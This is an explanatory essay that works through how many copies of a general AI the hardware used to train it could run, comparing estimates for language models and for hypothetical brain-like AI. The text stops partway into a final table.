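# How many copies of a general AI its own training hardware can run

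## What a copy is and how to count the copies a cluster can run

Companies train large AI models on clusters of specialised chips. After training, the same chips can run the finished model, usually as many separate instances, or copies, at once. The number of copies they can run is a basic input to forecasts about general AI, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person could do from a computer. It determines how much work a new system can do on the day its training ends. Ten copies would amount to a small team. Ten thousand would roughly equal the staff of all the leading AI laboratories, according to a tally in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). A hundred million would equal the number of knowledge workers in the United States, according to the figure Li and Bye (2026) use for comparison in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*.

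Informed people hold views near both ends of that range. Published estimates for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, run from hundreds of thousands of copies to hundreds of millions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects general AI to come instead from brain-like AI, a hypothetical kind that would learn by the same principles as the human brain and about as efficiently. For brain-like AI, the same calculation can give one copy, ten or a few hundred. The dispute is over the inputs to the calculation, which is little more than one division.

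### Training, running and FLOP

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to get an output. Training means finding good values for the parameters. The chips run the model on some examples, measure how far off the output was, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat this with more examples for weeks or months. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished parameters to do work, which does not change them in today's language models. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. Each new token takes one pass through the model.

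Nearly all of this is arithmetic, so engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a pair of numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Training compute is an amount, the total FLOP that the training run took, while running compute is a rate, the FLOP/s needed to run one copy at human speed. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which is two for each parameter that takes part in producing the token.

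A top AI chip of 2022 could perform roughly 1e15 (a one followed by fifteen zeros) FLOP/s. The leading model that year, Nvidia's H100, cost $34,000, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a chip of this class draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Halving the precision of the numbers a chip works with roughly doubles its operations per second, so two people can correctly quote different FLOP/s for the same chip.

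### What counts as one copy

For forecasting, a copy is one running instance of the trained model, doing its own work at about human speed. Windows on Theory's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) argued that running models need a lot of hardware, and that the models of the day already needed dozens of chips just to store their parameters. People tend to assume instead that anyone can clone an AI without limit, probably because the file that holds the parameters is so easy to duplicate. However, one set of parameters in memory can serve many instances at once, each with its own task and its own record of the work so far, so counting files or chips doesn't give the number of copies.

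Li and Bye use nearly the same unit. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model. Because an agent can run through nights and weekends, Li and Bye estimate that 1.9 billion agents running nonstop would match the working hours of 8 billion full-time workers. The ratio is about 4.2, which is the 168 hours in a week divided by a 40-hour working week. A count of copies and a count of "workers" can thus differ by a factor of four even if copies and workers are equally skilled.

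### Copies at once and copy-years

Take a cluster that delivers P FLOP/s, and a model of which one copy needs r FLOP/s. The copy count N is then

N = P / r

Outsiders often don't know P. They may have an estimate of the training compute, C, and of the training time, T, which is how long the run took on the calendar. That is enough, because a cluster that got through C operations in time T must have delivered C / T operations per second on average. Putting C / T in place of P gives

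N = C / (r × T)

In this form, the effect of a longer training run on the number of copies depends on what is held fixed. If C is fixed, a longer run means fewer copies, because a builder who takes twice as long over the same total needs only half the chips. If the chips are fixed, training for twice as long doubles both C and T and leaves N unchanged. Longer training on a given cluster may produce a better model, but it doesn't increase the number of copies unless it also lowers r.

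A related quantity leaves the calendar out altogether. Divide the training compute by what one copy uses in a year (about 3.16e7 seconds) and the result is a number of copy-years:

Y = C / (r × one year)

Y is the number of copy-years that the compute used for training could have supported. Twenty copy-years could be 20 copies for a year each or one copy for 20 years. The number of copies the hardware can run at once is Y divided by the training time in years, or N = Y / T.

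In a toy example, 1,000 chips, each delivering 1e15 FLOP/s, train a model for 30 days. The table shows the calculation for two values of r.

| Quantity | r = 1e15 FLOP/s | r = 1e14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster speed, P | 1e18 FLOP/s | 1e18 FLOP/s |
| Training time, T | 30 days (0.082 years) | 30 days (0.082 years) |
| Training compute, C | 2.6e24 FLOP | 2.6e24 FLOP |
| Copies at once, N | 1,000 | 10,000 |
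| Copy-years, Y | about 82 | about 820 |

If r is 1e15, each copy uses one chip, so the cluster runs 1,000 copies at once. If they all work for another 30 days, they will do 82 copy-years of work, and the cluster will do as much arithmetic as it did in training.

Writers often confuse N and Y. "Enough computing to run so many copies for a year each" gives Y, but readers tend to remember it as the number of copies that can run at once. For any training run shorter than a year, that number is too low. A budget of 300 million copy-years, spent over 100 days, implies hardware that can run about 1.1 billion copies at once. The mistake hardly matters at that scale, since either number would swamp the existing workforce, but it matters a great deal when Y is small. Suppose training takes 20 copy-years, roughly the length of a human upbringing. A builder who finished training in one month has hardware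 for 240 copies, one who took a year has hardware for 20, and one who took 20 years, the pace of a human childhood, has hardware for one.

### The computing one copy needs

Nobody has measured r for a general AI because none has been built. The usual stand-in is the human brain, the only system known to have general intelligence. Joseph Carlsmith, in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. The method he trusted most gave a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, and he put the chance that more than 1e21 is needed at somewhat under 10%. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), started from Carlsmith's work, adjusted it downwards, and called 1e14 FLOP/s a very conservative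 upper bound. That is about the speed of one high-end gaming graphics card of the time.

Both figures are estimates of what should suffice, not of what the first working system will use. Carlsmith compares the question to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when there is one old bridge nearby to study. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but not whether fewer would do, and a wasteful builder could still use more. Byrnes's figure is for a system that people have already spent a few years making more efficient, so a first version could need considerably more.

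A range of 1e14 to 1e15 is still a reasonable input, as long as the tenfold spread carries through to the answer. A much wider range makes the calculation nearly useless. AI Impacts' *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* divided the world's total computing power by that of one brain. The answer was somewhat under a hundred million extra minds with a small estimate for the brain (3e13), but about a hundred or a thousand with a median one (1e18).

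### Trading copies for speed

N counts copies at human speed, but the hardware could also run fewer copies faster. If each copy runs at s times human speed, then N × s = P / r, so a cluster that can run ten copies at human speed can in principle run one at ten times that speed. A single fast copy avoids the need for coordination and finishes sooner when each step of the work depends on the one before, but ten slower copies are just as good for ten separate jobs.

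In practice the trade gets worse the further anyone pushes it. Language models produce tokens one after another, so extra chips can't start on later tokens before the earlier ones exist. They have to split the work on each token and exchange results, which takes time. Each chip also becomes less efficient when it handles fewer requests. Chips can do arithmetic far faster than they can fetch numbers from memory, and they make up for it by using each fetched parameter for many requests at once. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* reports that a chip's total output is highest when it serves many clients at the same time.

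Two benchmark runs give a rough sense of how much total output falls when a system runs fewer, faster sessions. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists one run of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in which a single session received 216 tokens per second, and another in which 64 simultaneous sessions received about 40 each, or about 2,560 in total. The single session was more than five times as fast, but its system produced less than a tenth as many tokens per second. The runs used different chips (Nvidia's B300 for the single session and the B200 for the 64), so the comparison is rough, but the gain in speed was far too small to make up for the other 63 sessions. A builder with hardware for 1,000 copies should not count on being able to run one copy a thousand times faster instead.

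Slowing the copies down makes room for more of them, but memory also limits their number, because each copy needs memory for its own work in progress. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how a shortage of memory can leave the rest of the chip underused.

### Whether the chips work equally hard

Using C / T for P depends on one more assumption, that the chips are as productive when they run the model as they were when they trained it. Chips never reach their rated speed in either job. The fraction they do reach is their utilisation, and training, which pushes huge batches of examples through the model together, tends to get more out of them than running does. The correction is a simple ratio:

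N = C / (r × T) × (utilisation in running / utilisation in training)

If the chips in the toy cluster reached 40% of their rated speed in training but only 10% when running copies, the cluster could run 250 copies instead of 1,000. This correction applies whenever r counts useful operations, as it does in the brain-based figures.

Software and chip design can also move the ratio the other way. Jason Li of Epoch AI has built an index of running capacity that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that measure, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A copy count based on FLOP/s alone can therefore be off by almost a factor of two within a year.

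Epoch AI did this division for OpenAI in 2025. It estimated that the company had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips set aside for running models and, assuming 5% to 30% utilisation, that they performed around 1e25 FLOP a day. That is 1.2e20 FLOP/s, or about 2.4e14 FLOP/s per chip, well below the chip's rated speed. Dividing the total by an r of 1e15 gives roughly 100,000 copies, while an r of 1e14 would give a little over a million.

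Epoch AI's preferred estimate was higher, at 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It reached that number by comparing the tokens that OpenAI's models produce in a day with the tokens that would match a person's working day. The 7 million work eight-hour days, while the 100,000 run around the clock, which explains a factor of three in the gap of about seventy times. Most of the rest comes from r. GPT-5 could not do everything a person can, but on the tasks it could do, it needed far less arithmetic for an hour's worth of human work than a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform in that hour.

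## Why the hardware that trains a language model can run so many copies of it

Estimates based on the brain require a guess at r, the computing one copy needs. Language models require less guesswork, because engineers know roughly how many operations a model performs per token, both in training and in running. The number of copies can then be calculated from a few facts about the training run, without knowing the model's size.

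### How the model's size cancels out

A model with p parameters needs about 2p FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training costs about three times as much. The model first makes the same forward pass over the text, for 2p. The training software then works backwards from the errors to find how each parameter contributed to them, which takes about another 4p. Training on D tokens therefore costs

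C ≈ 6 × p × D

The largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8e25 FLOP, which matches Meta's reported figure.

A copy that produces s tokens per second needs r = 2 × p × s. Putting both expressions into N = C / (r × T) gives

N = (6 × p × D) / (2 × p × s × T) = 3D / (s × T)

with T in seconds. The parameters cancel because a model ten times as large needs ten times the computing to train on the same text, and each copy needs ten times the computing to run.

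A cluster that trains on D tokens in T seconds processes D / T tokens per second. Generating a token takes a third as much computation as training on one, so the same chips can generate 3D / T tokens per second. If each copy generates s tokens per second, the cluster can run 3D / (Ts) copies. This number is large because a cluster processes trillions of tokens within weeks during training, while a copy working at roughly human pace needs only tens of tokens per second.

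The model's size cancels only if the training time stays the same. A builder who trains a larger model on the same text with the same cluster has to train for longer, so T goes up and N goes down. The number of copy-years, Y = 3D / (s × one year), doesn't depend on p or T. Companies have mostly bought more chips instead of training for longer. As of 2024, the leading models had trained for at most 180 days, and about 100 days was common.

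### Llama 3 70B as an example

Meta's model card for Llama 3 (2024) has most of the inputs for the 70-billion-parameter version. It trained on over 15 trillion tokens and took 6.4 million hours of H100 time. Meta's training clusters had about 24,000 of these chips each, so the run would have kept one cluster busy for 267 hours, or about 11 days (9.6e5 seconds). At 40 tokens per second for each copy,

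N = 3 × 1.5e13 / (40 × 9.6e5) ≈ 1.2 million

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) gets the same number from the measured output of a chip, without using the amount of training text. One H100 running this model produces about 2,000 tokens per second in total. A cluster of 24,000 chips therefore produces 48 million, which is enough for 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens per second each.

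The agreement is partly luck, because this example happens to need no correction for a difference in utilisation between training and running the model. Meta's chip-hours imply about 2.7e14 useful FLOP/s per chip in training, and producing 2,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model takes 2.8e14 FLOP/s.

The figure of 2,000 tokens per second is plausible but probably a little high. NVIDIA's *Wide Open* describes a test in which one H200 chip running the same model produced about 3,000 tokens per second, enough for 300 users at 10 tokens per second each. But the H200 has more and faster memory than the H100, and each user got only a quarter of the speed that devrandom wants for each copy.

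At 10 tokens per second, the same chips could run 4.7 million copies, and the training run was worth about 140,000 copy-years (1.4e5).

Llama 3 70B is far from a general AI, but devrandom assumes that a general AI built in a similar way would have a similar ratio of training to running. In support, devrandom estimates that a child takes in about 6e15 bits of raw sensory data in 20 years, compared with about 2e14 bits in Llama 3's training text. However, the number of copies depends on how much computing the learner does on its data, which a comparison of raw bits doesn't measure.

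### Why growing data sets have raised the count

If size cancels, D is the main thing that has changed over the years. The table applies the formula to three models, assuming each copy produces 10 tokens per second.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | about 2,800 |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 1.8 trillion | about 17,000 |
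| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | about 140,000 |

GPT-3 is two and a half times as large as Llama 3 70B, but the compute used to train it would provide only a fiftieth as many copy-years, because it was trained on a fiftieth as much text.

Part of the growth in D comes from a 2022 finding by DeepMind researchers that, for a fixed training budget, a model does best with about 20 training tokens per parameter. People call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model in that work. With D = 20p, training compute is 6 × p × 20p = 120p², so parameters and data both grow with the square root of training compute. A builder who uses 100 times as much compute gets a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text. If the training time stays the same, the builder can also run ten times as many copies. A commenter on devrandom's post also noted that more parameters alone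 leave the ratio unchanged, but that larger models usually get more data too.

Companies have since gone well past 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 210 tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter version on about 1,900. Epoch AI calls this overtraining. It uses more training compute than necessary to reach a given quality, but the resulting model is smaller and therefore cheaper to run. A company that expects to serve millions of users will accept a higher training cost to save money on every token it later processes. Overtraining also increases the number of copies the company's hardware can run.

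Training by trial and error, a growing share of the total, also raises the number of copies. The model writes its own attempts at a task and then learns from them. Each token in these attempts takes about 8p operations, 2p to write and 6p to learn from, so the 3 in the formula becomes a 4 for that part of the training.

The more compute it takes to train a general AI, the more copies its builder can run on the first day, as long as the compute needed to run each copy grows more slowly than the compute needed for training. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten imagines a future model that takes a hundred million chips to train and fewer than a hundred to run, so its owner would have the hardware for at least a million copies when training ends. AI researchers call this a hardware overhang, meaning that enough chips to run many copies exist before the software does. The commenter adds that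 this is a feature of how people now scale neural networks and would not hold for many rival approaches to general AI.

### Estimates from 2022 to 2024

The early estimates are now mainly of historical interest, but their assumptions still appear in forecasts. In the best-known early estimate, his 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that whoever builds the first human-level AI could use the computing power used to build it "to run several hundred million copies for about a year each."

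In a footnote, Karnofsky assumed 1e30 FLOP for training and 1e14 FLOP/s for running one copy. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 1e16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Both figures come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, in which she estimated the computing needed to train a human-level AI partly from the computing the brain performs. Neither is the report's central value, since the running figure is a tenth of her central estimate and the training figure is about ten times what she expected to be available in 2036.

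The result is in copy-years, not copies running at once. For a language model running at 10 tokens per second to have the same ratio of training to running, it would have to train on about 3e16 tokens, some 2,000 times as many as Llama 3. That is possible, since models can write their own training data, but it is far more than any training run of that period used.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead based his estimate on an existing model, GPT-4. He assumed that training took 3e25 FLOP over 115 days, or 3e18 FLOP/s. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so he inferred about 500 billion parameters from Chinchilla scaling. Generating a token then takes 1e12 FLOP, so the cluster can produce 3 million tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second each, it can run 300,000 copies. The short formula gives the same answer, since 20 training tokens per parameter comes to 1e13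 tokens.

Outside analysts later estimated that GPT-4 has 1.76 trillion parameters, of which perhaps a tenth are used for each token. If that is right, the number of copies rises to between half a million and a million.

Davidson then assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the one before. Training compute would grow a hundredfold per generation and the compute needed to run each copy tenfold, so the hardware used to train GPT-5 could run 3 million copies of it, and the hardware used to train GPT-6 could run 30 million.

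Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected more copies than Davidson did. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted many millions of them, perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people, soon running at ten times human speed. The estimates differ mainly because Aschenbrenner expected the cost per token to stay flat while training compute grew. His evidence was that GPT-4 cost users less per token in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, because better algorithms had made up for the larger model.

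So far he has been about right on this point. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, a range that includes the 350 billion derived from the analysts' figures for GPT-4. Both estimates are outsiders' guesses, so this is a weak test. Newer models also produce many more tokens per task, which offsets some of the gain.

In late 2024, participants in a course run by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, showed how much the estimated number of copies depends on assumptions about the compute needed to run each one. They applied several methods to roughly the same future training run, which used about 2e29 FLOP over 100 days. This was close to the largest run that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030. In the methods that counted tokens, they allowed each copy 10 words, or 13.3 tokens, per second.

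| Assumption about running compute | Copies at once |
|---|---|
| It grows in proportion to training compute, at GPT-3's ratio | about 7,800 |
| It equals 1e15 FLOP/s, as for a brain | about 22 million |
| It stays at GPT-4's level | about 6.1 billion |

A fourth calculation multiplied the number of chips a leading company might have in 2030 by the speed at which each might run a much larger model. It gave about 20 million copies, close to the brain-based figure.

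The lowest number in the table is easy to dismiss because it assumes that a model of 2030 will read the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, and Meta was already using 50 times that amount in 2024. The assumption follows from fixing the ratio of training compute to running compute per token, which also fixes D. The highest number assumes that all the growth in computing goes into running more copies, and none into copies that each need more compute. When training compute grows 10,000-fold, a fixed ratio leaves the number of copies unchanged, Davidson's rule multiplies it by 100, and constant running compute per copy multiplies it by 10,000. These different assumptions alone account for most of the disagreement about future models.

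Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gives the least detail, but his figure is probably the most quoted. His definition of powerful AI, first published in 2024 and repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), requires that the hardware used for training can run "millions of instances" of the model, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. The number of instances matches the size of the clusters he expected by about 2027. The speed comes from the observation that models read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Together, the number and speed amount to at least tens of millions of copies at human speed. The 2026 essay's country of 50 million geniuses fits this range, but it is an illustration, not a calculation. His colleague Jack Clark was still on the same schedule in August 2025, expecting such a system to be "buildable end of 2026, running many copies 2027",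 as quoted in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*.

### How fast one copy has to work

More recent estimates start from chips that companies already have, so they don't depend on a guess about the size of a future training run. Their main uncertainty is s, the number of tokens a copy needs to match a person.

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI in 2025 combines the results of two different standards. Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced per day. The chips available for running models implied 10 to 100 trillion. Usage implied about 20 trillion, based on 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25% from other companies' software. Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

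Epoch AI then converted a person's working day into tokens. People think at around 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which gave OpenAI the equivalent of about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person for the same work, so Epoch AI also looked at software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on tasks of known length. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

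*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* proposes an even more demanding standard, which is to track whether future systems can stay within the low millions to low tens of millions of tokens per human workday. The next table takes this to mean 2 to 20 million. It applies each standard to the same hardware, the cluster that trained Llama 3 70B, and spreads the daily figures over eight hours.

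| Standard for one copy | Tokens per second | Copies on the Llama 3 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: a person's inner monologue | 1.7 | 28 million |
| Epoch AI: speed of human thought | 8 | 5.6 million |
| Davidson: a generous total for thinking, speaking and writing | 10 | 4.7 million |
| devrandom | 40 | 1.2 million |
| Epoch AI: GPT-5's token use on software tasks | 28 to 280 | 170,000 to 1.7 million |
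| *AI energy forecasts*: 2 to 20 million tokens a day | 70 to 700 | 67,000 to 670,000 |

The highest and lowest counts differ by a factor of about 400, although the chips and the model are the same. The standards based on human thought or speech are weaker because they assume that a token from a model accomplishes as much as a token from a person. Measurements of how many tokens a model uses to finish a job are a better guide, and they give lower counts. They also change with every new model and differ by task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need.

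Using prices avoids this problem. Milkweed's *Compute as People* compares the cost of AI services with the cost of renting chips. It concludes that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work on tasks that current models can do, which is equivalent to two workers per chip. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers, each working eight hours a day, is equivalent to about five per chip with the chips running around the clock, so the two methods agree to within a factor of three.

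Milkweed emphasizes how small the total is. Epoch AI put all of Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2024 at the equivalent of 4 million H100s, which would do the work of 8 million people at any moment. There are about a billion knowledge workers worldwide. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) similarly expects the number to be lower than most people think, but to grow faster than they think. It also warns against counting chatbot users as workers, since a chatbot spends most of its time waiting for the next instruction. The 300 users on Nvidia's H200 therefore count as 300 digital employees only if they all keep the model busy all day.

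Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The estimate of 7 million workers assumed 1.1 million chips, of which 44% ran models for users. With the same share and efficiency, OpenAI would have had about 11 million workers at the end of 2025. If its hardware quadruples again in 2026, the number will pass 40 million by the end of the year. A change in tokens per task could easily move this extrapolated figure by a factor of ten.

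### The AI 2027 forecast

The most detailed forecast of copies comes from AI 2027, a scenario in which AI research speeds up until superhuman AI arrives at the end of 2027. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projects that the leading company will then run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power. This would be equivalent to 50 million copies at human speed.

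Dean's more detailed projection for the same period is lower, at 600,000 copies that each produce 430 tokens per second. Dean takes human thinking speed to be about 10 words per second, so each copy would run at roughly 32 times human speed, and together they would be equivalent to 19 million copies at human speed. This is less than half the headline figure, although that figure is based on this calculation.

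Dean's method also differs from the others because it counts memory and memory speed instead of FLOP. The forecast is based on a hypothetical future chip package with 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes, and after a reserve for other uses, 11 terabytes remain for the copies' records of their work so far. That is enough for 440 copies at 45 tokens per second each, so 1,000 packages run 440,000 copies. If the operator instead spreads each instance of the model over ten packages and has it serve only ten copies, the same hardware runs 1,000 copies, 1/440 as many, at up to 1,350 tokens per second each, which is 30 times as fast.

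Only 6% of the computing goes to running the copies because researchers also need chips for experiments, which take 35% by late 2027. Most of the rest goes to training, data generation and customers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* also raises doubts about using all the training chips to run copies, because it is unclear where the company would then train its next model.

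The hardware forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Dean projected that the leading company would average 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's total grew from 386,000 to 1.7 million over that year, averaging about 1 million. The projected average for 2026 is 4 million, and another year of fourfold growth would bring OpenAI close to it.

But the number of copies depends at least as much on the model as on the hardware. Dean assumes that during 2027 the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while becoming vastly more capable, because AI researchers find much better algorithms. The growth in chips up to 2026 is no evidence for or against that assumption. If the model didn't shrink, the same memory and bandwidth would support far fewer copies or much slower ones.

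### Training once and running many times

Owners of a trained model can run as many copies as their hardware allows without paying to train it again. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the chips more than doubles the output.

The argument has two premises. The first is that output is proportional to running compute, since twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work. The second is that builders can trade training compute against running compute. A company can overtrain a small model to reduce running compute, or use less training compute and let the model try each task several times, keeping the best answer. If a company cuts training compute by a factor of x, it must raise running compute by a factor of x^k to keep output the same. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that k is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

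If C is training compute and I is running compute, the two premises together give

output = constant × I × C^k

If training compute is cut to one unit, then x = C. By the second premise, the same output then requires running compute of I × C^k, and by the first premise, the output is proportional to that amount.

Twice as many chips can provide twice the training compute and twice the running compute. Doubling the running compute doubles output, and doubling the training compute makes each unit of running compute 2^k times as productive, so output grows by a factor of 2 × 2^k. For example, a company that uses 1e26 FLOP for training and another 1e26 for running can double its output by running twice as many copies. If it also doubles its training compute and k = 1, each unit of running compute becomes twice as productive, and the company gets four times the original output from twice the compute.

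The trade has limits, which Epoch AI describes. It works over a few orders of magnitude at most, because extra training eventually stops making up for a lack of running compute, or the reverse. The argument only requires the trade to work near the company's existing ratio of training to running compute, because doubling both keeps that ratio the same. Even then, the gains must end somewhere, since a model needs at least about one operation to produce a token, however much it is trained. The first premise is also a simplification, because a million copies of one model may get in each other's way or make the same mistakes, and prices would fall as output grew.

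Within these limits, the effect can reinforce itself. Epoch AI describes a toy economy in which AI makes the chips it runs on, and all output goes into more chips. In an ordinary growth model, reinvesting a fixed share of output produces a steady growth rate. Here the rate rises, because a larger stock of chips both runs more copies of the AI and trains better ones. Epoch's model leaves out chip wear and every other scarce input, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its likely size.

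Human economies have increasing returns as well, because more people produce more inventions, which everyone can use. But a society cannot copy a trained person, so it has to educate each new engineer from the beginning, at nearly the same cost as the last.

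## How the count falls when training costs no more than a human upbringing

The ratio of training to running compute is easy to work out for people. In a side note to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes pointed out that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of that engineer's work. The comparison assumes that the brain, which uses the same tissue to learn and to work, computes at about the same rate throughout. On that assumption, an engineer's training uses 20 copy-years of computing.

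This number doesn't depend on how much computing a brain does. If running one copy takes r, an upbringing takes C = r × 20 years, and

Y = C / (r × one year) = 20

The count is 20 copies whether the brain performs 1e13 or 1e17 FLOP/s, but it depends on the assumed length of the upbringing. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report used 30 years, which Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, thought was far more than necessary. The smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, and even they haven't spent all 15 years learning as efficiently as possible. Using 15 or 30 years instead of 20 changes the count by a factor of 1.5 at most.

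### The size of the gap

Byrnes compared his 20 copy-years with Karnofsky's estimate on Cold Takes, which comes to roughly 300 million, about seven orders of magnitude more. Meta's Llama 3 70B falls between the two. If one copy produces 10 tokens per second, training the model took about 140,000 copy-years of compute, 7,000 times as much as a human upbringing.

The other three orders of magnitude come from the system Karnofsky had in mind, which nobody has built. Its training run would be about 160,000 times as large as Llama 3 70B's, but running each copy would take only about 70 times as much computing as running a copy of Llama. Evidence supports the gap of four orders of magnitude, but the larger gap also depends on a guess about how much training a far bigger model will need.

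The factor of 7,000 is the product of two ratios. At 10 tokens per second, a person would need about 47,500 years, or 2,400 upbringings, to get through Llama's 15 trillion training tokens. The model also needs three times as much computing to learn from a token as to produce one, whereas the computing needed to run a brain already includes its learning. Byrnes had no good explanation for why a brain can manage with so much less.

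The factor depends on how fast a copy has to work. It falls to about 100 if a copy needs 700 tokens per second to keep up with a person, and rises to about 40,000 if 1.7 are enough. The factor has also grown over time as companies have added training data. At 10 tokens per second, training GPT-3 in 2020 took only about 140 times as many copy-years as an upbringing.

### Fitting a childhood into two weeks

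With Y = 20, the number of copies the training hardware can run is

N = 20 / T

with T in years. Two weeks of training therefore leaves the builder with hardware for about 520 copies, compared with 20 after a year and one after 20 years. Since copies can work day and night, those 520 would put in the hours of about 2,200 full-time employees.

If training an AI took as much compute as running one copy of it for 20 years, and the training followed Llama 3 70B's 11-day schedule, the training hardware could then run about 660 copies at once, compared with 4.7 million copies for Llama.

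The number of copies, N, equals how many times faster the training is than a human childhood. Hardware that completes a 20-year upbringing in one year must do the computing of 20 brains, so it can run 20 copies afterwards. It can run only a few copies if training is slow, or if the AI needs much less computing to learn than a child does.

Training could be slow because the experiences of a childhood come one after another. To finish sooner, the builder has to run one learner faster than real time, or let several instances have different experiences and then merge what they have learned, which Byrnes calls "parallel experiences". If neither worked, extra chips would not shorten training, so the builder would buy enough for one learner, wait 20 years and have hardware for one copy.

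In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes gives reasons to expect faster training. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained on 1e23 FLOP in 14 days. Cotra estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 1e24 FLOP, based on 1e15 FLOP/s over 30 years. At AlphaStar's pace, this would take 140 days, which is about 80 times faster than a human learns. The same chips could then run about 80 copies at human speed.

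This works only if engineers can divide a brain-like algorithm among chips as well as they divided AlphaStar. A comparison by AI Impacts suggested they might not be able to. It rated brains and supercomputers by how quickly they pass messages between the points of a large network. On that measure, the best machines of 2015 could not quite simulate a brain in real time, let alone 80 times faster.

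Byrnes replied that the measure treats nearly every message as if it had to travel from one chip to another. If 400 chips simulate a brain together, each handles a cube of it about 13.5 millimetres wide, and most connections between neurons begin and end on the same chip. By his rough estimate, the traffic between chips would be about a thousandth of AI Impacts' figure. He also noted that chips are about ten million times faster than neurons, so engineers could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at parallel work and still get a hundredfold speedup.

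Experience could also be the bottleneck, for example if the AI had to spend tens of thousands of hours handling objects with a real robot and talking to people. Byrnes thinks this is very unlikely, because he expects videos, books and virtual environments to provide nearly all the experience the AI needs. A builder can feed these to the AI as fast as the chips allow.

Nobody can test these arguments while the algorithm is unknown. In 2021 Byrnes called it only plausible, by which he meant more than about 25% likely, that waiting for training runs would add less than five years to the development of such an AI.

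### Training on ten chips

Four years later, Byrnes made bolder and more specific forecasts in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He guesses that human-level AI will need about one consumer gaming card to run at human speed, and that the same card will be enough to train it from scratch. He expects training to take 1,000 times less computing than it took for language models in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, at 2e25 FLOP, so the new kind of AI would need about 2e22 FLOP.

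He expects a training run to take perhaps a couple of weeks. It might take many months on a single gaming card, but he thinks researchers will use at least ten H100s or something similar, which would still be cheap and almost impossible for a government to track. He doesn't think anyone would wait a year for a run that a few months of engineering could make much shorter. If he is right, slow training alone is unlikely to result in hardware that can run only one copy.

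The table shows how many copies a few small sets of hardware can run, and how long each would take to complete a 20-year upbringing. The values for r are Byrnes's upper bound (1e14 FLOP/s) and Carlsmith's estimate of what is probably enough (1e15 FLOP/s).

| Hardware | Copies, r = 1e14 | Copies, r = 1e15 | Upbringing, r = 1e14 | Upbringing, r = 1e15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
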